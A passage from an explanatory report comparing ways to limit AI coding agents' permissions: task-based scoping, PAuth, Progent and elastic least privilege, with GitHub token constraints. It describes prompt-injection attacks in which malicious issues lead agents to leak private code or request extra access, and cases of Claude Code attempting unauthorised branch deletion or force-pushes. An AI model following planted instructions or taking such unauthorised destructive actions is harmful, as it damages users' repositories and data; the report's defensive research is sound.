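These percentages also count the removal of permissions that the task needed, so they overstate how well strict systems perform. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. How often a system blocks legitimate work matters just as much, and the results on that measure were poor. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the department lists raised this to 23%.

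Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for a system to be ready for use. It should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks, and at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary, averaged across the types of permission. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, wrongly restricted only 11% of tasks at its main setting, but granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

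The rules about dangerous pairs made no difference in the main test, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. In two departments, agents lost internet access because they were allowed to read the database, even if their task didn't involve the database. In the third, which handled data and analytics, agents lost internet access because they were allowed to read uploaded files. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that it loses the second permission only after using the first.

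Many of the remaining mistakes came from permissions that were too broad. Permission to read the database covered both harmless and confidential records, and accounted for 34% of the risk left over from unnecessary grants. Splitting that permission in two might fix this, but a better classifier couldn't. GitHub's `repo` scope is much broader still.

For a coding agent, the provider could use the classifier's answer to request a narrowed installation token. The user normally picks the repository from a menu, so the classifier would only have to predict the permissions. A bug fix might get write access to code and pull requests, while a request to explain code might get only read access.

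If the error rate were similar, though, about one task in five would lack a permission it needed. When Cursor's agents couldn't open issues, some customers added personal tokens with much wider access. A provider that used task-based scoping would need to let users easily add just the missing permission, or they could resort to similarly broad tokens.

### Authorising exact operations

OAuth scopes authorise kinds of operation. A bank can ask a user whether an agent may make transfers, but an ordinary scope can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that authorises only the exact operations that the user's request implies.

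Adding more detailed scopes wouldn't be enough, because some details depend on information that the agent has yet to look up. Suppose a user asks an agent to check their Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. PAuth would handle the request like this:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
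2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which calls the bank should expect, including any conditions and calculations.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 and signs a record of the figure and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's record.
5. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and divides it by 4. The answer matches, so the payment goes through.

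If the agent asks for $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user first. This works even if an attacker fully controls the agent, because Chase relies on the signed request and Citi's signed record. The user also doesn't have to approve each step.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and let 71 of the tasks run without asking the user anything. The other 29 tasks left out a detail or referred to a file for it, and they also ran without questions once the researchers filled in the details. The result shows that the checks work as intended, but the researchers designed the bad calls themselves, and a determined attacker might find something they didn't try.

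None of the tasks involved writing code, and PAuth would probably suit that work much less well. A request to close issue 22 once pull request 31 has been merged is exact, so PAuth could handle it if GitHub supported the system. But a request to fix a bug doesn't specify which lines to change. PAuth can't predict what a language model will write, and it asks the user about any call that contains such text. A coding agent would presumably trigger a question every time it pushed new code.

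### Widening a policy only with approval

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place the limits between the agent and its tools. Progent compares every tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For a bug fix in one repository, the rules might look like this:

```
allow get_file_contents   when { repo == "payments-api" }
allow create_pull_request when { repo == "payments-api" }
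```

With these rules, the agent couldn't read another repository through its tools, and it couldn't merge its own pull request because no rule allows merging.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have planted. The model can propose changes as the work goes on. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, Progent adopts them automatically. If they allow even one additional call, somebody has to approve the change. An attacker might trick the model into proposing wider access, but the proposal would still need that approval.

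The solver can't determine whether an agent should get wider access. An agent might request access to another repository because it found that the bug is in a shared library, or because a malicious issue told it to read the payroll repository. Whoever approves the permission changes has to distinguish between these requests.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

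These results didn't depend on careful approval, which matters because people rarely reject prompts. The researchers had set Progent to accept every change, to imitate a user who approves everything. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so a reviewer would see few prompts.

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the first set of rules. With no changes allowed afterwards, these rules reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is good evidence for the basic idea of task-based scoping, since the rules came from the user's request alone. But Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the access the task needs, such as one that gets the agent to weaken a security check in the pull request the user asked for.

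### Making risky combinations more expensive

Parkinson and colleagues have proposed elastic least privilege, which gives the agent a budget for extra permissions. Nobody has tested it in a deployment.

The agent starts with a small amount of access and can lease more, up to a limit the owner sets. Each lease expires, and the agent pays for it by the minute from a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its leases. The agent can see the prices and give up a permission early to save money.

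The price rises as the session gets closer to a combination of properties that the owner has forbidden. The main example uses the three properties from the Agents Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already holds, the price is multiplied by:

```
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

| Properties held, out of three | φ | Multiplier s |
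|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Refused |

With all three properties, the formula would divide by zero. The system refuses the request before calculating a price, so the agent can't get the third property with any budget. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent has given up the permission that brought it.

The multiplier applies to the combined price of everything the agent has leased. Read access has a basic price of 1 unit a minute, write access 3, and administrative access 9. Suppose an agent has read an open-source project's public issues and must now fix a failing build there. The issues count as untrusted input, which gives the agent one property, so reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, because the agent could use it to publish data. Reading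 and writing together therefore cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

Repeated requests also raise the price. If the agent asks for write access 6 minutes after asking for read access, the price of writing is multiplied by about 1.22, and the price of holding both permissions comes to about 14 units a minute. An agent that reads for 6 minutes and then holds both permissions for another 6 spends about 9 + 84 = 93 units. If it had taken both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 240. Requesting the permissions in stages is also safer, because the agent can write for only 6 minutes.

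Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack, using a budget of 600 units that refilled at 5 a minute. A malicious issue contained instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requested access to a new private repository every minute and got eight before too little of the budget remained for another. About ten minutes later the budget ran out and the agent lost access to all eight. The system had already refused to let it open a public pull request, because that would have completed the forbidden combination.

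The ban on the combination stopped the leak in the simulation. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could read, and eight repositories is a lot. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the example doesn't show how a real system would perform.

The prices are useful mainly if agents respond to them. The study of labelled tools gives some evidence that they do, since most models used powerful tools less readily when they could see a cost. But those costs were fixed labels that the models could ignore. Nobody has tested prices that change during a session or a budget that can run out.

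The ban also works only if the system controls every way the agent can reach GitHub and knows which data is sensitive. If a user had saved a personal token in the sandbox, the agent could use it without penalty, and the ban wouldn't apply.

### Vague requests

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared remote repository. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

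Task-based scoping would have trouble with this request. On GitHub, the permission to push code to branches also lets an agent delete them, so the classifier couldn't allow pushes while blocking deletions. Progent's rules can be more specific, but they depend on how a language model interprets the request, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce rules that are too broad. Elastic least privilege, which doesn't interpret the request, would lease the agent write access if the budget allowed, and the agent could then delete the branches unless the owner had banned deletion.

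PAuth would ask the user, because the request doesn't name any branches. The agent could avoid a series of questions by listing the branches in a revised request for the user to sign. The user might read this request more carefully, because signing it is more like approving a plan than a command.

Anthropic's classifier shows how hard it is to work out automatically what a user has agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. The sample is small, but other systems that infer permission from a user's words could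 make the same mistake.

### Requests that ask for too much

Coding agents often get their tasks from issues, and in a public repository anyone can write one. If the text of the issue becomes the task description, an attacker can ask for extra permissions before the agent starts. Noyan warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The evaluation used only legitimate tasks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

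A provider could give the classifier only what the user typed, but "fix issue 22" contains very little information about what the agent needs. A safer design would let the classifier read the issue and cap the agent's permissions at a fixed limit that no description can change. In Noyan's system, the department lists set this limit. For a coding agent, the repository the user picked from the menu could set it.

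Progent and PAuth both assume that the user's request is honest. They deal well with malicious instructions that the agent finds later, because Progent requires approval for wider access and PAuth stops operations that the signed request doesn't imply. But if the user pastes a malicious issue into the request without reading it closely, both systems would treat the attacker's instructions as the user's own.

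Elastic least privilege would refuse the forbidden combination no matter who asked for it. Like GitHub Next's rule for private data, it would block some legitimate work unless the owner made an exception. An attacker could also make the agent waste its budget, which would delay the real task.

### Limits that a GitHub token can't express

Even if software works out exactly what a task needs, something still has to enforce the limit. An installation token can specify repositories and types of permission, but many of the limits in these proposals are more detailed.

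| Limit for the task | Can an installation token express it? | What else could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code in one repository | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| Push to one branch | No, write access covers the whole repository | GitHub's branch rules, or a push service like Copilot's |
| Comment only on issue 22 | No, the permission covers every issue in the repository | A proxy that checks each request |
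| Write for 20 minutes | No, the token lasts an hour | The provider, by revoking the token early |
| Publish nothing after reading private code | No, the token keeps no record of what the agent has read | A proxy that tracks the session |

Task-based scoping is the easiest of the four to use with GitHub today because it produces a list of permissions, and GitHub can limit an installation token to that list. If a developer has instead sent an OAuth app token through `/web-setup`, this doesn't work, and a proxy would have to enforce everything in the table.

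For services that accept only OAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the token, checks each operation and forwards the ones it allows. The protection then depends on the proxy working correctly. Progent can also run as a proxy without any changes to the agent, but then it doesn't check the agent's built-in tools. This is a serious gap for coding agents, which usually have a built-in tool for running commands. A script could contact GitHub directly if it found a token in the sandbox, so the provider would have to keep the token outside.

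The proxy would also have to interpret every kind of request GitHub accepts, or it could leave a gap like the one in Airut's repository limit. Checking that a request affects only a single issue or branch would take more work than checking its repository, and the provider would have to update the checks as GitHub changed.
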